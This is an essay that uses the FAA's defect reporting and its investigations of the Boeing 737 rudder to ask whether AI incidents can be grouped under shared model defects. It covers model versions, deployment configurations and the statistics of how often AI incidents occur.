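# Grouping AI incidents under one model defect: what aviation's fleet-wide defect reporting offers

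## Occurrences, reports and defects in aircraft and in AI models

In fleet-wide defect reporting, aviation authorities gather reports of individual failures, look for a cause that several of them share, and order a correction for every aircraft with that defect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States. A control that jams on one airplane can therefore lead to repairs on several hundred others whose crews never noticed anything wrong.

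People who collect AI failures have looked to aviation from the beginning. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, describes a public archive modeled in part on aviation's accident and incident records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also cites aviation, along with cybersecurity, as a precedent for its method. But besides keeping archives, aviation traces many records back to one fault and fixes that fault everywhere. Doing so requires separating three things that people conflate in everyday speech: what happened, the report about it, and the fault behind it.

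### The event and the safety issue

An *occurrence* is one thing that happened, described by what people saw or instruments recorded. The FAA calls this an "event", and its order on how staff handle failure reports, *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024), defines an event by its symptoms and leaves the explanation for later. For example, a pilot whose airplane banks on its own knows that it banked but may not know whether a computer, a cable or a gust caused it.

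In the order's example, a flight control surface, one of the hinged panels on the wings and tail, moves although nobody commanded it to. Investigators find that a circuit in the autopilot's computer failed. The movement is the event, and the circuit failure is the "safety issue" that engineers then evaluate and correct. The rule behind the example is that "The FAA renders safety decisions on issues/causes, not events." The same example appeared in an analysis order (FAA, 2012) that the FAA has since canceled, so the principle dates back to at least 2012.

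If the FAA instead grouped occurrences by symptom, a decision about "uncommanded movement" would have to cover every way a control surface can move by itself, including a frayed cable and a leaking hydraulic valve, even though fixing the cable does nothing for the valve. A faulty circuit that moves a surface on one flight might also switch off the autopilot in cruise on another, and the FAA would file those two flights separately. Because symptoms and causes don't match one to one, similarity between occurrences is at most a hint that they belong together.

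A *defect* is a fault in a design, or in a batch of copies, that can produce many occurrences. A wire that a mechanic pinched on one airplane is not a defect in this sense, because the fault is limited to that airplane. A design that makes such circuits overheat is a defect, and so is a fault in a run of circuits that a supplier built badly. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the part of the US Code of Federal Regulations on approving aircraft and their parts, covers products that are unsafe because of either kind, "a manufacturing or design data defect". Under the same rules, a manufacturer must report a defect that has left its factory if it determines that the defect could cause a fire, an engine failure or another listed occurrence, even if none has happened yet.

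The FAA's terms vary more between documents than its principle does. The FAA's *Order 8110.107B* (2023), which sets out how its engineers analyze safety data, lists "safety issue" only as a cross-reference to "hazard". The amended text of that order, *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), restores "safety issue" with a different meaning, roughly any information that suggests a concern nobody has thoroughly analyzed. The 2024 order on failure reports still uses the old meaning, and its chapter on accident investigation defines "occurrence" as an abnormal event that is neither an accident nor an incident.

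A *report* is a document about an occurrence, and one occurrence can have several. In aviation the basic document is the service difficulty report, which an operator or repair station sends to the FAA. For AI the reports are mostly public accounts, including press articles. The occurrences of interest are *incidents*, in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count for the AI Incident Database, as of March 2026, of 5,499 reports and 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four reports per incident. The ratio probably depends a good deal on what journalists find interesting, and a jump in reports may mean only that one failure made the news.

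### Trigger, root cause and fleet

In February 2024 the crew of a United Airlines Boeing 737 found their rudder pedals stuck as the aircraft rolled out after landing. According to Flying's *FAA Issues Safety Alert for Some Boeing 737 Operators*, the cause was an optional part, a Collins Aerospace actuator that helps steer the airplane on the runway. Some of these actuators had incorrectly assembled bearings, which let moisture freeze inside. More than 353 of them had gone to customers since 2017. The FAA issued its alert after an urgent recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. According to Assembly Magazine, the board had found the problem while investigating that one United flight.

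The stuck pedals are the occurrence, and the badly assembled bearings are the defect, which this time is in a batch of copies rather than the design. The freezing moisture is the *trigger*, the condition or input under which a defect produces a failure. An airplane can have a defect for years without encountering its trigger, or encounter it only when nobody would notice.

A *root cause* is a cause whose correction would have prevented every occurrence in a group. Correct bearings would have prevented all of these occurrences, while thawing the actuator would have freed only those pedals. An occurrence can have more than one root cause. Whatever went wrong on the assembly line is arguably another one here, since without it no bad actuator would have left the plant. FAA engineers record part causes and "people or process causes" separately, and pass the process causes to the office responsible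 for them.

A *fleet*, finally, is all the aircraft that carry a given defect. Ordinarily, United's fleet is every airplane United flies, and the 737 fleet is every 737, but the fleet for this defect is only the 737s with one of the bad actuators. The FAA similarly defines a fleet by the safety issue that affects the aircraft. So nobody can say which aircraft belong to a fleet until somebody has identified the defect.

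### One design, many aircraft

An engineer is justified in reasoning from one airplane to hundreds she has never seen mostly because of the *type design*, the single approved design from which a manufacturer builds every aircraft of a type. In US law, it consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that determines its structural strength, and certain limits on its upkeep. The eCFR text also includes any other data needed to judge "by comparison" the airworthiness of later products of the same type. The type design therefore serves in law partly as a basis for drawing conclusions about one aircraft from another.

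According to the US National Academies, the FAA issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for a manufacturer that can build to it, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that matches the design and is in safe condition. Each aircraft needs its own certificate because copies of the same design can differ, for example if one has a crooked rivet or an incorrectly installed bearing.

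The law on corrections also uses the inference from one aircraft to the rest. An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and also finds that other products of the same type design probably have the condition or will develop it. The second finding covers aircraft that may be flying without any problem. A directive still binds the owner if the aircraft has been modified or repaired in the affected area, and an owner who believes the change removed the danger must show that it did.

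### One set of weights, many conversations

The closest AI equivalent to a type design is a *model version*, meaning one fixed set of trained weights. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants, and they determine how it responds to anything it reads. The developer copies them onto many machines, which together handle millions of conversations. The weights stay the same until the next update, so one user's conversation does not change the model that answers another user.

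In one respect, grouping incidents under a shared defect suits AI models better than aircraft. Copies of a model's weights are identical unless a file is corrupted, so any defect in one copy's weights is in all of them. Airplanes of the same type only resemble one another, and one may have a fault, such as a crooked rivet, that the others lack.

In another respect it is worse, because hardly anybody uses bare weights. People use them with a *deployment configuration*, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator writes and the user usually never sees), the tools the model may call, the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and the settings that govern how the software picks its words. A hospital's appointment assistant and a teenager's homework helper can run on the same weights with entirely different configurations. A defect may be in the weights, in which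 case the fleet is every deployment of that version, or in one company's system prompt, in which case the fleet is one product. It may also depend on both the weights and the configuration, as when a weakness in the weights does no damage until the model can call a certain tool.

Product names do not reliably identify the model version involved in an incident. A developer can put new weights behind an old name, so two reports about the same chatbot may concern different versions. Products from different companies may also use the same version.

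A language model's answers can also vary even though its weights are fixed. The model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Changing a word in the question changes the probabilities, and the draw may differ even when the question is the same. Because each token influences the next, a small early difference between two answers can lead to very different text. An operator can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but conversational products generally leave some in.

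A tester who checks a report by repeating the user's question may see nothing wrong, even if the model has not changed since the user complained. Suppose a question draws a harmful answer 2 percent of the time. A tester who asks it ten times has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer (0.98 to the tenth power). With a hundred attempts, the chance is still about 13 percent.

### Why both counts matter

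A developer can count either the occurrences of an AI incident or the defects behind them. The number of occurrences shows how many people the harm has reached and whether it is growing, while the number of defects shows how much there is to fix. Suppose one model produces 600 incidents in a month, all from a single defect, and another produces 40 from fifteen different defects. The first model has done far more harm, but the second needs more repair work. A manager who sized the repair teams by the number of complaints would assign more people to the model with less to fix.

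Counting occurrences alone misleads in other ways too. The stuck rudder pedals were one incident, so a system that ranked problems by number of incidents would have put them near the bottom, even though several hundred bad actuators had already been delivered. Occurrences also rise with use. The FAA calculates an expected number of events by multiplying the probability of an event by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the defect could appear, such as flight hours or conversations. A defect that appears once in a million conversations will produce about twenty incidents a day in a service that handles twenty million conversations a day, and perhaps one a year in a small service with the same defect.

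Counting only defects is no more reliable, because a defect that gives people wrong doses of medicine counts the same as one that garbles their surnames. The total also depends on how broadly each defect is defined. The same month of failures might be recorded as three broad defects or thirty narrow ones, and without the underlying occurrences, an outsider cannot tell which grouping is better. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes a related difficulty in incident databases, a tension between studying each incident in depth and covering every similar one, and proposes a lighter kind of record, the variant, for close repeats.

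### The objection

This approach assumes that there is one fault to find. In the rudder actuators, a technician could open one and see that the bearing was wrong, in July as well as in January. A large model has no such part to remove. Nobody wrote the rule that failed. Training adjusted billions of weights together, and many of the same weights contribute to both good and bad answers. A skeptic can therefore argue that a learned system's failures vary with its inputs and may share no fixed fault.

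Suppose that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to one user and invents a court ruling for another. Both answers are false but stated confidently, and somebody files them under one defect, "makes things up". The skeptic will reply that this only names a symptom, the same mistake made by the office that sorts its files by uncommanded movement. Calling the weights the common cause does not help, because every answer comes from the weights, including the correct ones. Tying each defect to the exact wording that triggered it leaves about as many defects as occurrences. A defect that could group incidents would have to be narrower than the weights as a whole and broader than a single wording, and the skeptic doubts that any fault has such a boundary.

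Defects in AI models are harder to deal with because so many things can trigger them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* pointed out that aviation accidents share a well-defined operating context, whereas people can apply intelligent systems in any context. An engineer can list the temperatures and humidities that an actuator will meet in service, but nobody can list everything that people will type into a chatbot.

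If the skeptic is right, grouping incidents may still be a convenient way to file them, but the step from one aircraft to the whole fleet has no counterpart in AI. A developer who corrected the reported cases would have no particular reason to expect the next one to go better. The disagreement can be at least partly tested by checking whether a single change, to the weights or to what surrounds them, can stop a whole group of different-looking failures together, including failures nobody had reported when the developer made the change.

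## How aviation authorities collect defect reports

Tracing several failures to one defect requires collecting reports of them in one place, in a form that allows comparison. In the United States, these reports go to the Service Difficulty Reporting System, an FAA database in Oklahoma City. Anyone can search it online, and the FAA's *Download Service Difficulty Reports (SDR) by Year* offers a file of all the reports from each calendar year.

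The duty to report goes back to a rule of June 1949. According to the FAA's 2024 order on the system, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, a predecessor of the FAA, wanted immediate reports of hazardous mechanical difficulties and a monthly report of chronic conditions that were collectively dangerous because they kept recurring. An office in Washington read the reports, sent summaries to the industry and followed up each hazard to make sure it was corrected permanently.

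The immediate report became today's SDR, and the monthly one became the mechanical interruption summary, which airlines still file by the tenth of the following month. Airlines no longer have to identify recurring problems in the summary, which matters for grouping. They now list flights interrupted or diverted by mechanical trouble that did not already require an SDR, and count the engines they removed early.

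### Who has to report, and how fast

Section 121.703 of the federal aviation regulations, which eCFR's *Subpart V—Records and Reports* gives in full, requires airlines to report 17 kinds of failure. They include fires and false fire warnings in flight, several types of engine shutdown, unintended landing gear movement, cracks and corrosion beyond the accepted limit, and failures of evacuation equipment, including during training. An earlier version had no list and covered any failure that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. People complained that this was too ambiguous, so the regulators added the list but kept a general requirement to report any other failure that, in the airline's "opinion", has endangered or may endanger an aircraft.

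The stuck rudder pedals on the United 737 would probably be reported under that general clause or not at all. No item on the list names flight controls. One item covers component failures that lead to emergency action during flight, but under the rule a flight ends at touchdown, and these pedals stuck after landing. A regulator who relied on the list alone could have missed the first sign of several hundred defective actuators.

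Airlines report defects in 24-hour blocks that run from nine in the morning to nine the next morning, and they have another 96 hours to submit each block. They must report even if some facts are missing, and file a supplement when they learn more. The FAA extended the deadline from 72 hours to 96 in 2005, partly to reduce the number of supplements. According to the FAA's *Service Difficulty Reporting System (Air Operator/Air Agency/General Aviation/Unmanned Aircraft Systems)* (2023), if an aircraft is out of service for more than 72 hours, the 96 hours begin only after it is approved for return to service. A crack that mechanics find on the first day of a two-month overhaul may therefore reach the database two months later.

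Repair stations, the certified shops that overhaul aircraft and parts, have a similar duty under section 145.221 to report any "serious" failure, malfunction or defect within 96 hours of discovering it. Many work on a component without ever seeing the airplane, so the database accepts reports about a component alone.

Under section 21.3, manufacturers have only 24 hours to report after they determine that a reportable failure has occurred, but the investigation before that has no time limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists 13 occurrences they must report, including flight control failures that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. They need not report a failure that they attribute to improper maintenance or use, or one that somebody else has already reported to the FAA. Their reports go directly to an FAA certification office rather than to the SDR database, so an outsider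 who downloads every SDR will not see what the manufacturers told the FAA about the same defect.

Reporting is voluntary for private owners, their mechanics and most of the rest of general aviation. The FAA encourages them to file a "malfunction or defect report" and lets them do so anonymously.

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires the people it covers to report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*. Their organization then has up to 72 hours to pass the details to the national authority, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if EASA certified the organization. A separate 2015 regulation lists the occurrences that must be reported, according to Aerossurance's *Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, and organizations must also run a voluntary system for what the mandatory one misses. For manufacturers, point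 21.A.3A of the EU's Part 21 goes further than the American rule by requiring design approval holders to collect and analyze failure reports about their products as a standing duty. EASA also wants national authorities to tell it if they find that a company EASA certified never learned of an occurrence or did not deal with it properly.

### What a report contains

The FAA's *Service Difficulty Reporting System /SDRS User Manual* (2026) lists every field in the database and marks which ones a submitter has to fill in. These are the ones that matter most for grouping:

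| Field | Airline or repair station | Voluntary report | Use in grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make and model of aircraft, engine or propeller | Required for some system codes | Optional | Finds failures on the same type |
| System code | Required | Optional | Finds failures in the same system |
| Part name, maker and condition | Required | Optional | Finds the same kind of part, failing in the same way |
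| Part number | Optional | Optional | Identifies the exact part, whatever aircraft it is on |
| Part's serial number | Optional | Optional | Can point to a bad batch |
| Part's hours and cycles in service | Optional | Optional | Helps separate wear from early failure |
| Narrative | Required | Required | Describes the circumstances, including possible triggers |

The four-digit system code identifies the part of the aircraft where the trouble occurred. For codes 6100 to 6199, for instance, the submitter must also name the propeller. An engineer who suspected the 737's actuator could search by the code, which would return a mixture of unrelated steering troubles, and then narrow the results by part name. The part number would distinguish the suspect actuator from others that do the same job. Hours in service would help her judge the cause, since parts that fail soon after installation are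 more likely to have been defective when they left the factory than parts that fail after years of use.

The form has no separate field for the trigger. If moisture froze inside the actuator, an analyst will learn about it only if somebody mentioned the cold in the narrative. The regulation also requires an airline to give the apparent cause, with "design deficiency" among its examples, but this is one airline's early judgment about one aircraft.

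The database stores individual reports and does not count defects. Each report has its own control number, and the manual lists no field for a defect that several reports share. If the same circuit fails on thirty airplanes, the database will hold thirty records with nothing to mark them as one problem. Engineers identify a design fault only in later analysis. The FAA's *Supporting Statement Service Difficulty Report*, filed in 2024 to justify the paperwork, says that the type and depth of analysis depend on each analyst.

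The same filing gives a ten-year average of 57,938 reports a year, or about 160 a day, which appears to exclude voluntary reports. The FAA has the equivalent of two full-time employees to review the data and run the help desk. Its inspectors and engineers also read reports, but two people could hardly study that many narratives closely enough to notice similar failures in different cities.

### Failures that never reach the database

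Because airlines differ in what they report, the number of reports about a fleet is a poor measure of its aircraft's condition. The FAA warns against using it as one and treats a high number as a sign of participation and a good safety culture.

The best evidence of how much airlines' reporting rates can differ is from decades ago. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991), an audit for Congress, compared ten airlines that flew the Boeing 727. In 1988, one airline filed fewer than one report per aircraft and another filed more than six. The second airline might have had worse airplanes or reported defects more conscientiously, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Airline officials blamed the differences on vague rules and fear that the public would obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests.

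GAO also traced a 1990 defect in Boeing 767s, in which the skin was separating from the structure beneath it on the wing slats, the movable panels along the front edge of the wing. Four airlines found the defect on eight aircraft, and Boeing learned of all eight cases. Three of the aircraft belonged to US airlines, which were legally required to report the defect, but only one of those three cases led to an SDR. Boeing told the FAA about all eight before the agency had circulated that SDR to its engineers, and the FAA issued an airworthiness directive in September. An analyst using only the SDR database could not have seen that the defect affected more than one aircraft.

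This was apparently the usual pattern. Of the 64 FAA engineers whom GAO interviewed, 57 said that SDR data had never alerted them to a problem that led to a directive. They mostly heard about such problems from manufacturers first. The manufacturers' records were more complete, more timely, and worldwide in coverage, but no law required airlines to contribute to them or manufacturers to analyze them.

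Reports that did arrive were often hard to use. Of nearly 24,000 that scheduled airlines filed from 1987 to 1989, 41 percent lacked the part number, which one supervising engineer called essential for analyzing and correcting a problem. Without it, an analyst may not be able to tell whether two reports of a "broken actuator" concern the same product.

All reports now arrive electronically, so they no longer spend six weeks in a paper system, and GAO says the FAA changed its procedures to make the data more accurate, consistent and timely. But the part number is still optional, and the FAA still doesn't promise submitters confidentiality. Airlines also still fear disclosure. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* describes an audit in which airlines were reluctant to open a different set of safety records to the FAA, because the law does not fully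 protect those records from public requests.

### What counts as "serious"

Repair stations have argued with the FAA for two decades about the word "serious," which is supposed to limit the failures, malfunctions and defects they must report. Without it, they would have to report nearly every part they receive, because customers mostly send them parts that need work.

A 2001 rule replaced "serious defect" with the broader "failure, malfunction, or defect", according to the Federal Register (2003). After repair stations objected, the FAA put "serious" back in 2003. In August 2014 it removed the word again, mistakenly believing it had been inserted by accident, and restored it in November, days before the new rule took effect. This history comes from ARSA, the repair stations' trade association, which campaigned for the word and so is not neutral. But the FAA itself agreed in 2017 that "serious"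 was "not well defined or interpreted consistently".

ARSA and its allies, including Boeing, had proposed a test that year. A shop that found an unknown or unusual cause of failure would report it if a manufacturer or an airline would have to. The FAA's 2024 order contains nearly the same test and extends it to failures caused by a design or production defect.

The test keeps the FAA from receiving many reports about worn-out parts, but it makes the database worse at showing how often a familiar failure recurs. A shop that replaces the same seal two hundred times may regard it as ordinary wear and report none of the replacements. If the seal wears out because of a bad design, the shop may not be able to tell, and the database will lack the repeated reports that might have revealed the defect.

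### Duplicates and neglect

One failure can also produce several reports. If an engine quits in flight, the airline has to report it. The shop that opens the engine may find a cracked blade and have to report that, and the engine's manufacturer may have to file a report too. If all three do, anyone who treats each report as a separate occurrence will count three failures.

Several rules are meant to prevent duplicate reports. A repair station may file on an airline's behalf, but it must then send the airline a copy and may not report the same failure again. An airline that also holds the design approval need not file an SDR for a failure it has reported as a manufacturer. These rules depend on each company knowing what the others have filed, and it is unclear how many duplicates get through. In 2024 the FAA cut its estimate of the reporting burden, partly because the previous analysis had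 "most likely double counted submissions" or grossly overestimated them. That error was in a paperwork estimate and does not measure duplicates in the database.

The FAA's handling of the reports also deteriorated. A 1978 order set out who should review them and look for trends. GAO found that by 1991 the board meant to oversee the program no longer existed, and the data branch had shrunk from 17 staff to 7 and had produced only one trend report since 1985. The FAA canceled the order in July 2011 and did not replace it until March 2024.

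During those twelve years staff kept collecting and reviewing reports, largely out of habit. Then a reorganization abolished the regional offices that had done part of the work. In the 2024 order, the FAA admits that its management of the data had become "very inconsistent" and gives this as the reason for the new instructions. Two offices may have handled similar reports from that period quite differently.

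## How many aviation reports become one safety issue

The SDR database has no field for a shared defect, so somebody has to connect the reports afterward. Engineers in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service do this through a process called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data, or MSAD. The FAA order on MSAD divides the work into fifteen steps, the last two optional, and lets engineers run some steps at the same time or out of sequence.

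Engineers connect reports at several points, and no step merges them automatically. An engineer may connect two reports because an earlier directive already covers the hazard, the same part keeps failing, aircraft of another type carry the same part, or a colleague has recorded the same cause before.

### Sorting incoming events

Besides SDRs, engineers can use the failure reports that manufacturers send directly to the FAA, airlines' monthly summaries of interrupted flights, voluntary reports from airline employees, and the accident records of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The order also suggests Aviation Herald, which publishes news articles about accidents and incidents. These sources matter because the SDR database may hold only a fraction of the occurrences, as with the 767 wing slats.

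New events go through triage first. The FAA prefers to have a group do this so that a safety decision does not depend on one person. Any such group must include a senior engineer from the most affected discipline. The engineers work through a list of questions, some about urgency or security and others to determine whether an event joins an existing group.

If an existing airworthiness directive (AD) already deals with the hazard adequately, the engineer must link the new event to that directive. Suppose the FAA had ordered airlines to replace a faulty actuator, and a crew then reported stuck pedals on an airplane that still had the old part. The link would show that the event belonged to a known problem. If linked events kept coming from airplanes that already had the new part, either the correction did not work or the engineers had identified the wrong cause.

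The engineer must also consider whether the hazard is "cross-product", meaning that it may affect several of a manufacturer's product lines, or products from different manufacturers that share parts or processes. For example, a supplier may sell the same valve to two manufacturers whose aircraft fall under different FAA branches. Each branch might receive only one or two reports, so the engineer must identify the overlap and coordinate with the other branches and the FAA's Fleet Safety Section.

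If the risk is negligible, the FAA takes no further action but keeps the record and can reopen it if new information suggests a higher risk. If the event may be a hazard, the FAA assigns it to an engineer for investigation. An urgent hazard can lead to an emergency directive before the full analysis is complete, but the engineer must still finish the analysis afterward.

### Looking for repeats

Engineers also search old data for patterns, which the FAA calls trending. They can run a search once or continuously. The order suggests tracking repeat events within a model or across models, parts that airlines replace unusually often, and combinations, such as an event that happens only when two particular parts both fail. Any potential hazard they find goes to triage like a new report.

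Trending depends on someone choosing what to search for. The order defines it as looking for items that meet specific criteria or exceed set guidelines, and advises engineers to concentrate on "anticipated concerns". This makes sensible use of limited time, but it works better for known kinds of failure than for new ones. An engineer tracking worn seals could easily miss the first two cases of a fault nobody has thought of.

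### The review board

The assigned engineer estimates the hazard's risk to the fleet. If the risk is high enough, or the engineer wants a mandatory correction, the engineer takes the case to a corrective action review board. The manager of the responsible certification branch and a technical advisor co-chair the board. At least three engineers other than the presenter attend, along with specialists in flight testing, production, and aircraft operation and maintenance.

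The presenter normally has to describe the hazard, give the risk and causal analyses, and list previous similar incidents. Reviewing that list gives the board another chance to connect separate occurrences, since someone from flight testing may remember an event that the engineer did not find. Someone who did not perform the risk analysis must check it beforehand, and the FAA recommends that the people presenting a case not decide it.

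The board tries to reach consensus. It can accept the engineer's recommendation, choose another action, or postpone the decision until the engineer has more information. If the members cannot agree, the branch manager decides. If the calculated risk is above the FAA's guideline and the board chooses to do nothing, the manager must sign a memo accepting the risk.

### When the FAA requires a causal analysis

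For an obvious cause with an obvious remedy, the engineer can simply record the cause and move on. The order requires a structured causal analysis in five situations:

- The causes are unclear.
- An earlier correction did not work.
- The hazard involves a complex system, for example several systems or software.
- The hazard is high-profile, for example because people have died.
- The review board asks for an analysis.

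Almost any AI incident would qualify because software is involved, and most would probably qualify because the cause is unclear too.

In a structured analysis, the engineer traces the chain of events, usually in a cause-and-effect diagram, and lists possible solutions. The engineer then records the causes using a common taxonomy so that later searches can find them. If one engineer wrote that a valve "stuck" and another that it was "binding", a colleague searching for either word would miss the other's report. The record must also include a statement of the problem.

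An analysis can reveal several causes, and the FAA sends each to whoever can correct it. The engineer deals with a fault in the part, usually by recommending a correction for the fleet. A production error goes to the office that oversees the manufacturer, and a maintenance or operating problem goes to the FAA organization responsible for that area. If the FAA's own rules or certification work contributed, the engineer must notify the office in charge of them. The same event can therefore belong to several groups, such as an engineer's list of valve failures and an inspector's list of repair shop errors.

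### The legal test for a directive

Section 39.5 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR) sets a two-part test for an AD: a product must have an unsafe condition, and that condition must be "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The test does not mention a cause or a minimum number of occurrences. One cracked part can be enough if the crack started at a corner that every copy of the part has, while twenty cracked parts might not be enough if a different mechanic had dropped each one. The FAA can also act before it knows why a part fails, if it has grounds to expect the same condition in other aircraft. If it later finds that a directive omitted some affected products, it replaces the directive with a broader one. According to the FAA order, it need not repeat the numerical risk analysis if the unsafe condition is the same.

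### The Boeing 737 rudder

The hardest part can be recognizing that two occurrences have the same cause. In the 1990s the NTSB took eight years to connect two crashes and a near-crash of Boeing 737s, even though it had investigated the first crash for 21 months.

On March 3, 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was on final approach to Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right, pitched down and hit the ground about nine seconds later. All 25 people on board died. NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 585* (1992) attributed the crash to "undetermined reasons". The investigators thought either the flight controls had malfunctioned or the airplane had met a rotor, a rolling mass of air that strong winds can produce near mountains.

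*Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), the NTSB's later report on the second crash, explains why the evidence from Flight 585 was poor. The flight's data recorder stored only altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the times when the crew used the radio. It did not record how far the airplane had banked or the position of the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that turns the nose left or right. Fire had also damaged the rudder's power control unit, the hydraulic device that moves it, too badly for investigators to test the complete unit.

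That unit contains a valve with two metal slides, one inside the other. When a pilot presses a pedal, the slides uncover openings that let hydraulic fluid push the rudder left or right. Boeing had used two slides so that if one jammed, the other could still direct the fluid correctly. In meetings with the FAA in 1965, Boeing officials acknowledged that pilots might not notice a single jam, and that it might remain undetected until somebody removed and examined the valve.

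The investigators of flight 585 came close to finding the cause. In July 1992, a United ground check on another 737 showed that the rudder could move opposite to the pilot's command if the valve's inner slide jammed against the outer one and pushed it to its stop. This could happen only in valves whose small manufacturing variations added up in a certain way. The investigators measured flight 585's valve, found that it was not one of these, and ruled out that kind of reversal. They did not yet know that a different jam in the same valve could also reverse the rudder.

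They also knew that two pilots had complained about the rudder in the week before the crash. One said it occasionally moved abruptly for no apparent reason. Mechanics replaced parts of the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections, and returned the airplane to service.

### A second crash and a surviving airplane

On September 8, 1994, USAir flight 427 rolled to the left near Pittsburgh after flying through the wake of another airliner, and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. Because there might have been an unintended rudder movement, the NTSB reviewed everything it had collected on flight 585. The FAA began a critical review of the 737's flight controls that October, and its 1995 report recommended investigating the two crashes together.

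Flight 427's rudder unit was in much better condition. Investigators replaced its damaged external parts and ran it through the manufacturer's acceptance test several times, and it worked. It also worked when they applied sudden loads, put gas in the hydraulic fluid or simulated an overheated hydraulic system. They tried jamming similar valves with small chips of metal and other materials. Only one chip caused a jam, and it left a mark on the slide. They had found no such mark in flight 427's valve. As late as October 1996, the NTSB told the FAA that testing had revealed no anomaly in either airplane that could have caused its crash.

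By then a third 737 had gone out of control, but it landed safely. On June 9, 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517 yawed and rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia. The captain said he "stood pretty hard on the pedal" to turn it back, but the pedal felt stiffer than usual and the rudder did not seem to respond normally. The airplane's speed probably helped, because below a certain speed a 737's other controls cannot overcome a rudder that has moved as far as it can. Flight 517 was flying at about 250 knots, compared with 160 for flight 585.

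Because everybody survived, investigators could interview the crew and test the rudder unit. The recorder had also stored 11 measurements, including how far the airplane banked.

### How the investigators found the reversal

In the most revealing tests, in August and October 1996, investigators cooled flight 427's rudder unit to about −40°F and then injected hydraulic fluid at 170°F. The unit responded normally to several commands, but then its input lever stuck for about five seconds. A new unit worked normally under the same conditions. Data from the October tests showed that the outer slide had briefly jammed against the valve's housing. When investigators took the valve apart, they found no damage or marks, so an unmarked, undamaged valve was no longer evidence against a jam.

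Boeing engineers then noticed something odd in the data, so they deliberately jammed the outer slide of another unit and applied a full rudder command. The force bent the internal linkage enough for the inner slide to travel past its intended stop, which sent the fluid the wrong way. A pilot who pressed the left pedal could get right rudder, and pressing harder would not help.

The NTSB tested a new unit and the units from the Eastwind and USAir airplanes to see how far from center the outer slide had to jam before the rudder stalled or reversed. In one direction, this took a jam at 38 percent of the slide's travel in the new unit, 17 percent in Eastwind's and 12 percent in USAir's. In the other direction, it took 54, 30 and 41 percent. The Eastwind and USAir units were more vulnerable in both directions, but a comparison with a single new unit cannot show how unusual they were.

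All three units worked normally if the tester moved the control gently, so the reversal required both a jam and a command faster than the unit could follow. In a parked 737 with a jammed valve, a hard push could make the pedal come back against the foot. Investigators could usually move the pedals slowly through their full range without a problem, so a routine check could miss the jam.

Gusts at Colorado Springs and the wake near Pittsburgh, which had looked like alternatives to a rudder fault, may instead have given the pilots a reason to push hard on the pedals.

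### How strong was the grouping?

In 1999 the NTSB concluded that all three airplanes had most likely suffered the same kind of jam and rudder reversal. It described such reversals as transient and extremely rare, and noted that 737s had flown 92 million hours. An analyst watching for an increase in reversals would have found almost none to count.

No investigator found a valve that was still jammed, and the temperature difference that jammed flight 427's valve was larger than normal flight would produce. NTSB's *Findings* (2022), which republishes the agency's conclusions, suggests that some combination of tight clearances, temperature, particles in the fluid and "other unknown factors" caused the jams. The NTSB had identified a way for the rudder to reverse and had good evidence that this had happened, but it could not explain why the slide stuck on those particular days.

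Boeing disputed the explanation for flight 427, proposing that the crew had pressed the left pedal in response to the wake and kept it there. According to AVweb's *USAir 427*, the company argued that a theoretical explanation could become the "probable cause" only with conclusive evidence, and the pilots' union replied that some valve jams leave no marks. The NTSB searched for any airline pilot who had held full rudder in the wrong direction until control was lost and found none. The cockpit recording captured the first officer grunting, although the rudder inputs in Boeing's account would have needed no more than 70 pounds of force. These are good reasons to doubt Boeing's account, but they support the reversal only indirectly.

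The case for including flight 585 was the weakest. Its rudder unit had burned, and because nobody knew the exact winds, several simulated sequences could match the recorded flight. In the best match, the outer slide had jammed at the very end of its travel, but investigators found it in the neutral position after the fire. A temporary jam could explain this, but it could also explain a lot of other evidence, so this explanation isn't very strong support for including the flight.

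The competing explanation, a rotor, had also become less plausible. In 1997 scientists measured rotors near Colorado Springs that turned at up to 0.05 radians per second. Winds on the day of the crash were two or three times stronger than during those measurements and might have produced rotors turning at 0.15, but simulations indicated that extreme control difficulties required about 0.6. The NTSB had reason to reclassify the crash because a rotor now seemed unlikely and a reversal mechanism was known from the other airplanes. It adopted the revised report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), on March 27, 2001, ten years after the accident. According to the NTSB, the report gave flight 585 the same probable cause as flight 427 and removed it from the agency's list of four unexplained airliner accidents.

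Better flight recorders might have shortened the delay. The NTSB criticized the FAA for failing to require them promptly, especially on 737s, and said the failure had made it significantly harder for investigators to identify dangerous conditions.

Searching for similar symptoms would have been of limited use. Eastwind's captain had felt taps on the right pedal on May 14, almost four weeks before the upset, and said that the bump at the start of the upset felt identical. Mechanics had replaced the rudder power control unit between the two events, which suggests that the cause was outside the unit, perhaps in the damaged wiring that investigators found leading to it. A group of "737s with rudder bumps" might have mixed wiring faults with valve jams, and it could have left out flight 427.

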